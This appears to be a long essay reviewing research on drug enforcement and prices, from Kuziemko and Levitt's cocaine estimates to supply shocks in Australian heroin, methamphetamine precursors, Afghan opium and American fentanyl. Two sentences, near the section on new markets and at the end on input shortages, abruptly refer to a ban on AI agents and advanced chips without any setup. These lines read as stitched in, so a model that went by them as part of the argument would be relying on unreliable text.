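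Most American data on drug prices come from undercover purchases by the Drug Enforcement Administration, which records the price, weight, purity and place of each one. Purity matters because dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting the drug and keeping the price of a packet the same. Adjusted for purity, cocaine became much cheaper in the 1980s. Its price changed little in the 1990s, except during brief shortages, and then fell by about 25 percent between 2000 and 2007.

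Market size is the hardest thing to measure, and nobody can calculate enforcement intensity without it. Household surveys miss many heavy users, some of whom are homeless, yet heavy users account for 84 percent of spending on cocaine and 93 percent of spending on heroin. Changes in survey methods can also create false trends. In 2002, the main American survey began paying people $30 to take part. The number who said they had ever used marijuana rose by 10.5 million in a year, although only 3 million people reported trying it for the first time.

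Government analysts combined several weak sources to estimate the number of chronic users, meaning people who took a drug on at least eight of the previous 30 days. They estimated that the numbers of chronic cocaine users and chronic heroin users each fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000. An earlier set of estimates had shown heroin use recovering in the mid-1990s, but the revised figures did not. Caulkins and Reuter therefore rely only on the safer conclusion that neither market grew during those years. Since the number of prisoners rose steeply, the average seller's risk must have risen too.

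### Kuziemko and Levitt's estimate

Kuziemko and Levitt tried to estimate what cocaine would have cost if punishment had not increased. A single national trend can't answer that, so they compared states, asking whether the price held up better where punishment increased more. In simplified form, their equation is

price = *b* × (drug arrests per resident) + *c* × (share of drug arrests leading to prison) + other influences.

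The other influences include unemployment, income, a constant for each state and a constant for each year. The state constants remove lasting differences between states, such as distance from the Mexican border. The year constants remove changes that affected the whole country, such as cheaper smuggling. The coefficients *b* and *c* then depend on how each state departed from its own average and from the national trend.

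They measured prices with a state index they built from the undercover purchases and with an existing index for 31 cities. The table gives their results for 1985 to 1996.

| | 1985 | 1996 | Estimated effect on the price of cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug arrests per 100,000 residents | 460 | 600 | +6% to +11% |
| Share of drug arrests leading to prison | 2.6% | 6.1% | −1% to +4% |
| Both together | | | +5% to +15% |

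An earlier working paper by Kuziemko and Levitt (2001) estimated the combined effect at 10 to 15 percent. On either estimate, cocaine would have become even cheaper without the extra punishment. If the elasticity of demand was −1, users bought 5 to 15 percent less than they otherwise would have.

This effect is small for such a large change in policy. Together, the two rows of the table imply that the number of people sent to prison for drug crimes per capita tripled in eleven years. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of the cocaine price in the 1990 breakdown, so one might have expected tripling that risk to raise the price by nearly 50 percent. The estimated effect is less than a third of that, though the comparison is rough because 1990 falls in the middle of the period.

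#### Problems with the estimate

The paper is about imprisonment but provides little direct evidence that imprisonment raised prices, because nearly all of the estimated effect comes from arrests. In every version of the analysis, the effect of imprisoning a larger share of arrested people is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, even though that share more than doubled while arrests rose by only 30 percent.

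Arrests are also the less reliable of the two measures, because they depend on the size of the drug trade as well as on the police. Suppose cocaine becomes fashionable in a city. The price goes up, more people sell, and police who catch the same proportion of sellers as before make more arrests. The equation would then attribute the price rise to arrests, although buyers caused it. Conversely, if police make more arrests when cocaine is plentiful and cheap, high arrest rates will coincide with low prices and the equation will understate the effect of enforcement. Kuziemko and Levitt say it's hard to judge the direction of the bias in advance. Their measure also includes arrests for every illegal drug, so a campaign against marijuana smokers counts as pressure on cocaine dealers.

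The price data are also flawed, because the agents' purchases are not a random sample and some recorded prices are plainly errors. Kuziemko and Levitt discarded the cheapest and most expensive 5 percent of purchases in each year, and the results made no sense when they kept them. Random price errors would only make the estimates less precise, but the estimates were already imprecise. When the researchers allowed each state to follow its own trend, the results became too uncertain to interpret, so they could not rule out that arrests and prices were drifting in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

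#### What the extra imprisonment cost

Even if the estimate is right, the policy was expensive. Americans consumed about 300 tonnes of cocaine a year, so a 15 percent reduction would be 45 tonnes. Imprisoning drug offenders cost about $12 billion a year, or about $270 for each gram not consumed, which was two and a half times the street price. If the reduction was only 5 percent, the cost was $800 a gram. Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that cocaine does about $50 of harm per gram, including harm to the users themselves.

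Imprisoning drug sellers may also prevent other crimes, since many of them commit robberies and burglaries. But prisons with limited space released other inmates early, so every two extra drug prisoners added only about one person to the prison population. Kuziemko and Levitt estimate that the growth in drug imprisonment reduced violent and property crime by 1 to 3 percent, and think it unlikely that the policy was worth its cost.

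### What other studies found

Pollack and Reuter reviewed the studies of whether more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raised prices at the level of the trade that the authorities had targeted, from production to retail. This test is lenient, because a crackdown on importers would pass if it raised the import price, even if users paid no more. Pollack and Reuter still found little evidence that tougher enforcement raised prices, and a modest amount of weak evidence that it did not. Kuziemko and Levitt's result is more favourable to enforcement, but they found that tripling imprisonment raised prices by only 5 to 15 percent.

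Studies of drug seizures are easy to misread. Researchers found that drug prices in Canberra moved with the quantity seized. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that the lost drugs, which suppliers can usually replace cheaply, were not the cause. Some seizures also lead police to break up a smuggling organisation that supplied much of the market, and that can raise prices. A study that counts only kilograms does not separate these seizures from the rest, so it may find an effect in one place and none in another.

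#### Comparing Britain and the United States

Caulkins and Reuter also compare markups in countries with different levels of enforcement. Drugs cost less per gram in bulk, and the price of a deal is roughly proportional to its weight raised to a power *b*. If *b* is 1, there is no bulk discount, and the smaller *b* is, the more the price per gram rises between the wholesaler and the street. For cocaine in Britain, *b* is about 0.87, which implies that the price per gram rises 2.5-fold between a kilogram and a gram. One American study found 0.83, which implies a 3.2-fold rise. A later American study found 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the level of the market, which implies an even larger markup.

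The risks and prices model predicts this pattern, since American enforcement is tougher. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because for heroin the older American study found almost exactly the British figure and only the newer one found a difference.

#### Replies to Pollack and Reuter

In *Yet another dimension of the ineffectiveness of supply-side interventions*, a commentary published alongside the review in *Addiction*, Mejía (2014) agrees with the review's conclusion but thinks it shows too little about cause and effect. To measure the effect of enforcement, researchers need changes in enforcement that are not responses to the drug market. Such changes are rare, and politicians seldom let anyone assign enforcement at random.

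Mejía also explains why the effects of enforcement might fade. Enforcement encourages suppliers to find better methods, and some of these may stay in use after the pressure has eased. When governments sprayed coca fields with herbicide, growers coated the leaves with molasses to keep the poison out. Traffickers disguised cocaine chemically to defeat standard tests and catapulted sacks of drugs over the Mexican border.

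He also points to an apparent contradiction. Several studies find that tougher enforcement causes more violence. The usual explanation is that enforcement raises prices, which gives dealers more revenue to fight over when demand is inelastic. If enforcement barely affects prices, something else must cause the violence. Kuziemko and Levitt suggest that when police remove a dealer who controls an area, rivals may fight to take his place. That could happen without a change in price, so the two sets of findings may be compatible.

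Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, argues that governments should worry less about raising suppliers' costs and more about what kind of criminals dominate the trade. Police would concentrate on traffickers who are especially violent, work with terrorists, corrupt the state or have won the loyalty of local people. Felbab-Brown still favours some enforcement against the rest. In Afghanistan, destroying poppy fields strengthened the insurgency, but weak enforcement let corruption grow and angered many Afghans.

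#### Who should have to prove their case

Pollack and Reuter think researchers should do more than ask for further studies, their usual response to evidence this poor, because governments spend billions and imprison hundreds of thousands of people partly because they believe that enforcement raises prices. They think some rich countries should probably spend less on enforcement, especially on long sentences for street sellers. Caulkins and Reuter propose halving the number of Americans locked up for drug offences, from 500,000 to 250,000.

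These recommendations depend on who should bear the burden of proof and on the known harm prison does to inmates, their families and their neighbourhoods, so they don't require the effect on prices to be zero. Neither recommendation applies to new drugs, because nearly all the studies examined markets that were already large.

### Enforcement swamping

The drug-policy researcher Mark Kleiman, who had developed the risks and prices model with Reuter, explained in 1993 how a growing market can overwhelm the police, an effect called enforcement swamping. Suppose that users buy 1,000 kilograms of a drug a year and the courts imprison 100 sellers, or one for every 10 kilograms. If sales then grow tenfold, to 10,000 kilograms, and the number of sellers imprisoned grows fivefold, to 500, the courts imprison one seller for every 20 kilograms. The risk attached to each kilogram has halved, even though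 five times as many sellers are imprisoned.

As the risk falls, sellers can also accept a lower price, so more people buy and the same police effort has to cover a larger market, which lowers the risk further. A government that notices only that arrests are at a record high may think its enforcement is working.

Swamping could explain part of the fall in cocaine prices in the 1980s, especially in the early years, when sales may have grown faster than imprisonment. Caulkins and Reuter think it could also explain why heroin became cheaper, because the same police, courts and prisons deal with both drugs, and a boom in cocaine leaves them less capacity to deal with heroin dealers. Price movements provide some support for this. American cocaine prices followed American heroin prices more closely than they followed European cocaine prices, and the same pattern held in Europe. If coca and poppy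 production determined retail prices, each drug's price should have moved similarly in America and Europe.

But the cocaine trade was changing in other ways too. Many of the early sellers were fairly well-off people who supplied friends in nightclubs. By the end of the decade, full-time dealers were selling on street corners, and the south-western border had replaced Miami as the main entry route. Some of these changes probably made the trade more efficient. Kuziemko and Levitt likewise read lower prices together with higher consumption as a sign that supply had expanded.

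Swamping doesn't explain why prices kept falling after the late 1980s. The number of chronic users fell and the number of prisoners rose, which should have reversed the process and pushed prices up. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that weaker demand and less violence may account for the slow decline after 1990. Most of the total fall came earlier, while the market was still expanding, so swamping leaves less of it unexplained than the comparison between 1985 and 2005 suggests.

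### Tipping points

If a larger market is safer for sellers, a police force that can suppress a small market may fail to shrink a large one. In an invented example, a drug costs $20 a unit to supply, apart from the risk of punishment. The police force is fixed in size, and sellers as a group would want $7,000 a week to accept the punishments it causes. If they sell *Q* units a week, they therefore need a price of 20 + 7,000/*Q* dollars. Buyers want 1,000 − 10*P* units a week at price *P*.

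| Units sold per week | Price sellers need | Price buyers will pay | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $160 | $95 | Sales shrink |
| 100 | $90 | $90 | Tipping point |
| 200 | $55 | $80 | Sales grow |
| 400 | $37.50 | $60 | Sales grow |
| 700 | $30 | $30 | Sales are stable |
| 800 | $28.75 | $20 | Sales shrink |

Below 100 units a week, the risk per sale is so high that the trade dies out. Above 100, buyers will pay more than sellers need, so the trade grows to 700 units. It then stays there, since small increases or decreases tend to reverse themselves.

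The punishment needed to suppress the trade depends on how large the market is when the police begin. At sales of 10 units a week, punishments equivalent to a loss of about $800 for sellers are enough to make the market shrink, while at 50 units it takes $3,750. To break up the mass market, the police would have to impose more than $16,000 a week until sales fell below 100. Doubling enforcement to $14,000 would reduce sales from 700 to about 540, but they would return to 700 once enforcement went back to normal.

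The tipping point in this example is one-seventh the size of the mass market. Caulkins and Reuter report that in almost all models it is much nearer the low level than the high one, perhaps at a tenth or a fifth of the eventual market. In the example, this is because the risk per sale falls fastest when the market is small. Growth from 50 to 100 units cuts it from $140 to $70, while growth from 650 to 700 cuts it by less than a dollar. Other effects also keep the tipping point low. When a drug is rare, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and other people are more likely to disapprove of using it, but each additional user changes this little once the drug is common.

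These results depend on the models' assumptions. In the example, police effort stays the same however large the market grows. If police effort grew in proportion to sales, the risk per unit would be constant and there would be no tipping point. Researchers have also found it very difficult to test the models against data.

The way dealers sell is better evidence that an illegal trade can settle into two different states. In a city with 1,000 hidden dealers, the first to sell openly on a street corner will soon be in jail, but if hundreds sell openly, each is fairly safe because the police have so many others to pursue. Several police crackdowns have pushed open markets back into hiding. However, people may use roughly the same amount of the drug whether it is sold openly or in hiding, so these successes don't show that police can reduce a mass market to a tiny one.

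### Why new markets may be easier to suppress

Caulkins and Reuter give further reasons to expect enforcement to work better early on. Use of a new drug can spread quickly because users introduce their friends to it. The number of importers and large wholesalers may grow more slowly, since newcomers mostly learn the business by working with someone already in it. If the number of users doubles every year while importing capacity grows by half each year, after four years there are 16 times as many users but only about five times as much capacity. Arresting an importer at that stage removes supply that nobody else can quickly replace, whereas in a mature market the remaining importers can order more.

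Street dealers are also easier to replace in a mature market. People who have served prison sentences for dealing have poor chances of legal work, and many go back to selling. Buyers know several sellers, so they can switch to another when one is arrested and shop around for a lower price.

Preventing a sale may also achieve more at the start. Someone who never tries the drug can't introduce it to others, so preventing one new user may prevent several more. People who haven't formed a habit may also respond more to price, although the evidence for this is weak.

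Caulkins and Reuter admit that these arguments are mostly theoretical. If the arguments are right, a ban on AI agents would be easier to enforce before many people relied on them.

#### Drugs that never spread

Very few countries have turned a mass drug market back into a small one. Caulkins and Reuter's main example is communist China, which suppressed its opium market in the 1950s. They also mention a movement that controlled Myanmar's main opium-producing area and drastically reduced production there between 1998 and 2007. Both used a degree of coercion that no democracy would accept, and Caulkins and Reuter know of no democratic government that has done the same. The American cocaine and heroin markets shrank between 1900 and 1930, but this may have been because the original bans led users who were unwilling to buy illegally to quit.

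Enforcement may have stopped many more markets from forming. People can abuse many substances, but cannabis, opiates, cocaine and certain amphetamines account for most use of purely illegal drugs. Far fewer people use PCP, GHB, ketamine, LSD and mescaline. Pollack and Reuter also note that chemists develop many attractive new drugs every decade and very few become popular.

Enforcement is only one possible reason these drugs stayed rare. Users may like them less, or fashions may have changed before the drugs caught on. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how popular each drug would have become without enforcement, and they would need data from the early years, when hardly anyone was collecting any. A drug that stays rare attracts little attention, so the cases that would best support early enforcement are the least likely to appear in the statistics. More studies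 of large markets cannot fill this gap.

Methamphetamine in Missouri is closer to a usable comparison. The drug was popular on the West Coast in the mid-1990s but not in Missouri, where it became common over the next 15 years. Missourians' tastes probably didn't change that much, and legal products usually spread across the country far faster. Caulkins and Reuter infer that the ban and its enforcement may have delayed the drug by a decade or more. If so, they saved lives, though they didn't prevent the market. But the ban alone could have caused the delay, since illegal sellers can't advertise or open branches, so we can't tell much from this example about whether extra policing would have helped.

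### Cocaine markets today

Cocaine is more abundant than ever. *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, part of the United Nations drugs office's 2026 World Drug Report, estimates that producers made about 4,100 tonnes in 2024 (plausible range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times as much as in 2014. The area under coca almost tripled over the same period, so each hectare also yielded considerably more cocaine. The planted area grew by only 2 percent in 2024, compared with 35 percent in 2021.

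Seizures also reached a record, and UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* finds that they have broadly kept pace with production. The similar growth rates matter more than the correlation of 0.95 between the two from 2005 to 2024, because any two quantities that rise for twenty years will be strongly correlated. If officers seize four times as much from a supply that is four times as large, they intercept the same share, and the odds of losing a shipment stay the same. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that UNODC itself used seizures to infer that methamphetamine production is growing by 13 percent a year, which is reasonable only if the share intercepted is fairly steady.

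Cocaine users are also getting a purer drug. UNODC's *Cocaine purities* shows that the average retail purity reported by countries rose from 43.5 percent in 2010 to 59.4 percent in 2024. Wholesale purity rose much less, from 61.7 to 68.9 percent, which suggests that dealers now dilute the drug less before selling it. Even if the retail price of a gram of powder had stayed the same, the price of a pure gram would have fallen by 27 percent. The averages weight all countries equally, regardless of size, so they are only a rough guide to what most users buy.

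*Cocaine* (2026), from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), reports that retail purity in Europe was 44 percent higher in 2024 than in 2014. That alone would reduce the cost of a pure gram by 31 percent, and the price of the powder fell too. Yet seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, according to *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), from the United Nations information office UNRIC. This resembles the United States in the 1980s, when enforcement and consumption rose while the price fell. Traffickers may have increased their shipments to Europe about as fast as seizures grew. Cheap cocaine would also have made each seized kilogram cheaper to replace.

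The quantity of cocaine seized in the European Union then fell from 419 tonnes in 2023 to 330 tonnes in 2024, although the number of seizures rose. The quantity fell by 64 percent in Belgium and 36 percent in the Netherlands, which EUDA attributes partly to tougher controls at the big ports. It doesn't think less cocaine was being sent to Europe. Traffickers were using smaller ports, moving cargo between vessels at sea and hiding cocaine chemically in materials such as plastic, from which laboratories in Europe later extracted it. These methods presumably cost more, but there was little sign of scarcity. In 2025, cocaine residues in waste water rose in 48 of the 85 cities with comparable data and fell in 16.

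These figures can't tell us what cocaine would cost in Europe if the ports had fewer inspectors. Caulkins and Reuter warned in 2010 that falling prices and rising use do not prove that enforcement was wasted, because a market can grow even while enforcement is doing some good. They thought cocaine use in parts of Europe might be too widespread to eradicate but still spreading, and that enforcement there could at least slow the spread.

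## Sudden supply disruptions

Customs officers in Europe have seized record amounts of cocaine without making it scarce, but illegal drugs do sometimes run short. Caulkins and Reuter give these purity-adjusted prices per gram for some of the best-recorded disruptions:

| Drug and country | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, United States | $190 (1989) | $235 (1990) | +24% |
| Methamphetamine, United States | $160 (1994) | $254 (1995) | +59% |
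| Methamphetamine, United States | $178 (1997) | $256 (1998) | +44% |
| Heroin, Australia | $750 (2000) | $2,250 (2001) | +200% |

These figures are annual averages, so they understate the peaks of most disruptions, which last less than a year. The American cocaine shortage of 1989–90 lasted about 18 months and raised prices by 50 to 100 percent at its worst. It apparently resulted from both American enforcement and the Colombian government's war with the Medellín traffickers.

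### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin in Australia cost three times as much in 2001 as in 2000, and overdoses fell by as much as 80 percent within three months. The price then fell, but a gram of pure heroin still cost $1,500 in 2002 and 2003, twice the old price, whereas most drug markets recover within a year or two.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One account begins with three large seizures in 2000, all from a smuggling organisation that supplied both Australia and Canada.

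- In January, officers seized 126 kilograms at Bangkok airport. Nobody claims that this affected the market in either country, and the organisation stayed in business.
- In September, officers seized about 100 kilograms in Vancouver. Researchers compared the city's heroin market in the 30 days before and after, and found no change.
- In October, officers seized 357 kilograms. Canadian police had traced the Vancouver shipment to a front company in Fiji, and the operation that dismantled the company led to this third seizure.

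According to the Australian Federal Police, the October operation exposed both a sophisticated way of hiding heroin and the legal cargo route that carried it, and removed some very important smugglers from the trade. On this account, the Asian syndicates behind the shipments then looked for easier places to sell. Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible cause of the shortage, though others reject that explanation.

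The October seizure was also the largest of the three, so its size may have mattered. But a syndicate can usually replace lost heroin at the wholesale price, and replacing one shipment doesn't take two years. The long period of high prices is easier to explain if the syndicates lost a smuggling method or changed where they sold.

The shortage also led some users to enter treatment, and some of them may have stayed off heroin after supplies improved. Most people who try heroin first do so within a narrow range of ages, so a shortage in those years may keep some people from ever starting. But researchers have linked the shortage to more needle sharing, which spreads HIV, and they disagree about whether it pushed users towards amphetamines. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that new harms usually cancel or outweigh the benefits of such disruptions.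 Reuter told the magazine that a fair reading of the Australian research, at least until a few years ago, would show that the shortage had substantial benefits, even though methamphetamine use rose immediately afterwards.

### Methamphetamine's chemical suppliers

Methamphetamine makers need a precursor, a chemical they can convert into the drug. In 1995, many makers in the United States used ephedrine, which also had legal medical uses. That May, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors used by the country's illegal laboratories.

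*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used Californian records to track what happened next. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and the share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall noticeably.

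The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions took about 18 months to return close to their earlier levels, partly because producers had to find other sources and learn to use pseudoephedrine, a similar chemical in cold medicines. The disruption was one of the largest American enforcement has ever caused, and it reduced use for about a year and a half.

### Afghanistan's opium ban

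In April 2022 the Taliban banned opium poppy, the raw material for heroin, in Afghanistan, then by far the largest producer. Farmers still harvested most of that year's crop, but the United Nations drugs office estimates that opium output fell from 6,200 tonnes in 2022 to 333 tonnes in 2023. It was 433 tonnes in 2024 and 296 tonnes in 2025, so the ban had held for three harvests. Dry opium sold for about $570 a kilogram in 2025, less than in 2024 but still around five times its price before the ban.

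Heroin users in Europe, who mostly depend on Afghan opium, did not experience a shortage on the Australian scale in the first two years, mainly because Afghans had stockpiled opium. The United Nations office estimated that they held about 13,000 tonnes at the end of 2022, enough to meet demand until about 2027. The owners of those stocks profited from the higher price, while poppy farmers lost more than 90 percent of their opium income in the first year.

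The fivefold increase in the price of opium also affects users less than its size suggests. Making a kilogram of heroin takes roughly ten kilograms of opium, so an extra $470 per kilogram of opium adds less than $5 to the cost of a gram of heroin. If traffickers raise their prices only by that dollar amount, European users would hardly notice. A physical shortage would affect them once the stocks ran out, unless growers elsewhere had made up the difference. Myanmar has already overtaken Afghanistan as the largest producer, though it produces far less than Afghanistan used to.

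An earlier Taliban ban, in 2000–01, lasted only one season. Caulkins and Reuter think it affected European prices, and note a marked disruption in the purity of British heroin in 2003. That delay of about two years is another reason not to judge the present ban by its immediate effects on users.

### The fall in American fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. Mexican traffickers make most of the illegal American supply, using precursors from China. Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, including Caulkins and Reuter (2026), argue that a major disruption of the trade, possibly tied to Chinese government action, sharply reduced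 deaths in both the United States and Canada.

#### Evidence of a shortage

Deaths could have fallen because people wanted less fentanyl, which would have lowered its price, or because traffickers supplied less, which would have raised it. Reuter, interviewed by EMS1, saw little evidence of lower demand, since prices had not fallen.

Falling purity suggests that fentanyl in fact became more expensive. Petrova (2026) reports in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* that the average purity of seized powder fell from a peak of about 25 percent in 2023 to about 11 percent at the end of 2024. If the price and weight of a packet had stayed the same, pure fentanyl would have become 127 percent more expensive. With a price elasticity of demand between −0.5 and −0.9, consumption would have fallen by 34 to 52 percent. Deaths need not fall in proportion to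 consumption, but a shortage of this size could plausibly explain a large part of their decline.

Vangelov and colleagues also found that the number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. A smaller supply is a likelier reason than less police effort, because fentanyl was a political priority throughout.

Drug users on Reddit, a discussion website, complained increasingly about a fentanyl "drought" from July 2023. Use of the word rose 10 to 15 times, according to EMS1. Moderators temporarily banned posts about shortages, and the complaints surged again when they lifted the ban in mid-2024. People who discuss fentanyl on Reddit are not typical users, and one post about a shortage can prompt others. But the complaints began before the public debate about why deaths were falling, so that debate cannot have prompted them.

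Canada provides the main clue to where the shortage began. Canadian traffickers make much of their own fentanyl, so a crackdown on the Mexican border or a war between Mexican cartels should have left them largely unaffected. Yet opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and ambulance calls and hospital admissions also declined. Canadian laboratories found more fentanyl analogues, close chemical relatives that dealers may use when fentanyl is scarce. Canadian and Mexican producers both depended on precursor chemicals from China, so Vangelov and colleagues looked for a cause there.

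#### The role of China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to cooperate more on drug enforcement. China then removed online advertisements for precursors, closed some marketplaces and warned chemical companies against supplying drug makers. The Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* quotes the DEA's 2025 threat assessment, which cited signs that Mexican cartels were having trouble getting some key precursors and that some Chinese suppliers were wary of selling controlled chemicals abroad.

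Deaths and Reddit posts had changed direction several months before the two presidents met, which is a problem for this explanation. According to *Fentanyl Deaths Fall As Evidence Points To China Crackdown Trump Long Advocated* (2026), the researchers acknowledge this and suggest that Chinese enforcement may have begun quietly before the meeting. Vanda Felbab-Brown doubts this because relations between the two governments were strained at the time.

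The evidence for a shortage is therefore stronger than the evidence that China caused it. The comparison with Canada makes a shared source likely, but researchers have no record of precursor sales before and after the Chinese measures. In the American methamphetamine case, by contrast, researchers knew which companies closed and when.

#### Dasgupta and colleagues' regional test

The most detailed criticism comes from Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose and fallen when it fell. They read the monthly purity figures off a DEA chart and compared them with fentanyl death rates in four regions.

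| Region | Change in deaths, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity doubled) | Change in deaths, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity fell by 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Only the West shows the expected pattern in both periods. By these figures, purity was still 25.8 percent in September 2023, when deaths had begun to fall nationally.

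Dasgupta and colleagues also suspected that the original correlation between purity and deaths (0.37) came from shared trends, since deaths were more strongly correlated with inflation (0.63) and consumer confidence (−0.73). So they removed the part of each month's figure that earlier months could have predicted. After this adjustment, changes in purity explained almost none of the variation in deaths in the Northeast and Midwest while purity was rising, but about half while it was falling.

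They also question the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024, the DEA concentrated its testing on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than street drugs. Average purity would have changed with the mix of samples even if the purity of street drugs had stayed the same. The West supplied only 14 percent of the 2023 powder samples, and the South 44 percent.

This criticism seriously weakens the purity series as evidence, but it does less to weaken the case for a shortage. If the series is that unreliable, its failure to track deaths is poor evidence of how true purity affected them. The statistical test also had only 12 to 15 months in each period, and by removing trends it would have removed part of the effect of a shortage that built up steadily over a year. The table also shows deaths falling by 44 to 49 percent in all four regions within the same twelve months, after very different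 changes in the previous period, so something appears to have affected the whole country at once.

Evidence from pills avoids part of the sampling problem because a pill is already a retail unit. Caulkins and Reuter report in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?* that the amount of pure fentanyl in counterfeit pills fell at about the same time as the purity of powder did.

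Local Canadian data on fentanyl purity and deaths are mixed. In British Columbia, each extra percentage point of fentanyl in samples that drug users brought in for testing was associated with 0.072 more deaths per 100,000 people. The relationship was strong in some districts but absent or reversed in others. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, but purity stayed high until early 2024. Lower purity might explain the later fall in deaths, but not why deaths first began to fall.

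#### Other explanations

Overdose deaths in many American states also peaked before the supposed shortage. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) counts eight states where deaths peaked in 2020, 17 in 2021 and 20 more before mid-2023. Dasgupta links the earlier increases to successive waves of COVID-19. *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (Singer, 2026) describes a reply to Vangelov and colleagues by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who also see the pandemic years as a temporary departure from a long-run trend. They add that the pandemic may have killed many of the users most at risk, leaving fewer people likely to die in the following years.

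In *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), some of the supply researchers reply that the national decline began well after lockdowns ended and continued for two years. This timing is evidence against a simple return to normal after the pandemic, but not against the possibility that deaths fell because so many high-risk users had already died. The loss of high-risk users would continue after the pandemic and could produce a delayed fall in deaths.

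The number of people at risk may also have been shrinking for other reasons. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports that American doctors wrote fewer opioid prescriptions, down from 46.8 per 100 people in 2019 to 37.5 in 2023, so fewer people became dependent. A model published in 2022, before its makers could have known about a shortage, predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. But a gradual decline in new users doesn't easily explain a fall of nearly half within a year.

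Better treatment and wider distribution of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, probably saved lives too. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the Sources of the Decline in US Drug Overdoses*, examined five possible causes of the decline. They judged that two changes in the drug supply may both have contributed and that neither of two policy interventions had a substantial effect. They could not assess the fifth cause, an epidemiological one.

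Even if purity did fall, a shortage of precursors may not have been the cause. Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with sedatives such as xylazine, an animal tranquilliser, and some users responded by taking less. Dealers may have done this by choice, but that alone would not explain why users complained of a drought or why Canadian supply changed at about the same time.

The explanations are compatible, since fewer users and the end of the pandemic could have started the decline in deaths in many states before 2023, and a shortage could then have accelerated it. By Dasgupta's own count, deaths slowed most sharply in every region in 2024. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say how many lives the shortage saved.

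#### What happened after 2024

Deaths continued to fall, though more slowly. Overdoses from all drugs killed about 70,000 people in 2025, 14 percent fewer than in 2024 (Stobbe, 2026, *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025*). Dasgupta puts the number at 66,937 for the year to April 2026, which is 40.5 percent below the peak. Deaths still rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

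Urine tests measure fentanyl use independently of police seizures. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, followed patients in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. These declines are consistent with a weaker supply, although concentrations would also have fallen if patients had used less fentanyl.

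In the West, concentrations fell by 59 percent until the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268 percent in two years. That left them about 50 percent higher than in early 2023. Among westerners who died with illegal fentanyl in their bodies, evidence of powder became much more common and evidence of counterfeit pills became much rarer. Powder is usually stronger than the pills, and deaths began to increase in several western states in late 2024.

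The rebound in the West is hard to explain if a precursor shortage still limits production everywhere. Traffickers serving the West may have found new chemicals or new suppliers. Or the shortage may have ended everywhere, and other causes may be keeping deaths down outside the West. In either case, the disruption in the West lasted about as long as the American methamphetamine disruption of 1995.

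### Why removing an input differs from seizing stock

Caulkins and Reuter identify two ways enforcement can cause a shortage. Police can remove a large share of the suppliers at some critical stage all at once, or they can take away a method that most suppliers use, so that those suppliers all have to adapt at the same time. Peru's air force did the second in 1995, when it began intercepting the small planes that carried coca paste to Colombia, a route known as the "air bridge". This may have caused a brief American cocaine shortage before traffickers found other routes.

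An invented example shows why a lost input matters more than lost stock. Suppose users consume 10 tonnes of a drug a month and traffickers hold 20 tonnes in reserve. If police seize 10 tonnes, traffickers can supply everyone from the remaining reserve while they replace the loss. If police cut off a chemical needed for half of production, the market loses 5 tonnes every month. The reserve covers the gap for four months, so there will be a shortage only if traffickers take longer than that to replace the chemical, in which case supply halves.

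Whether users notice a supply disruption depends on the size of the reserves and how quickly suppliers can find a substitute. Afghanistan's ban removed most of the world's opium production, but the reserves were enormous. American methamphetamine makers apparently had small reserves, so the shortage arrived quickly, and it ended as they found other sources. Enforcement would be much more effective against a scarce input that suppliers could not replace for years, which is why advanced chips matter to a possible ban on AI agents.

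Arresting street dealers rarely creates this kind of shortage because there are so many of them. About a million Americans sold cocaine at retail each year, or roughly 3,300 in an urban area of a million people. Even arresting a few hundred at once would remove only about a tenth of the dealers in such an area. Farmers are also too numerous. More than 2 million Afghans grew poppies or harvested opium in the mid-2000s. There are fewer exporters and smugglers, but many others could replace them.

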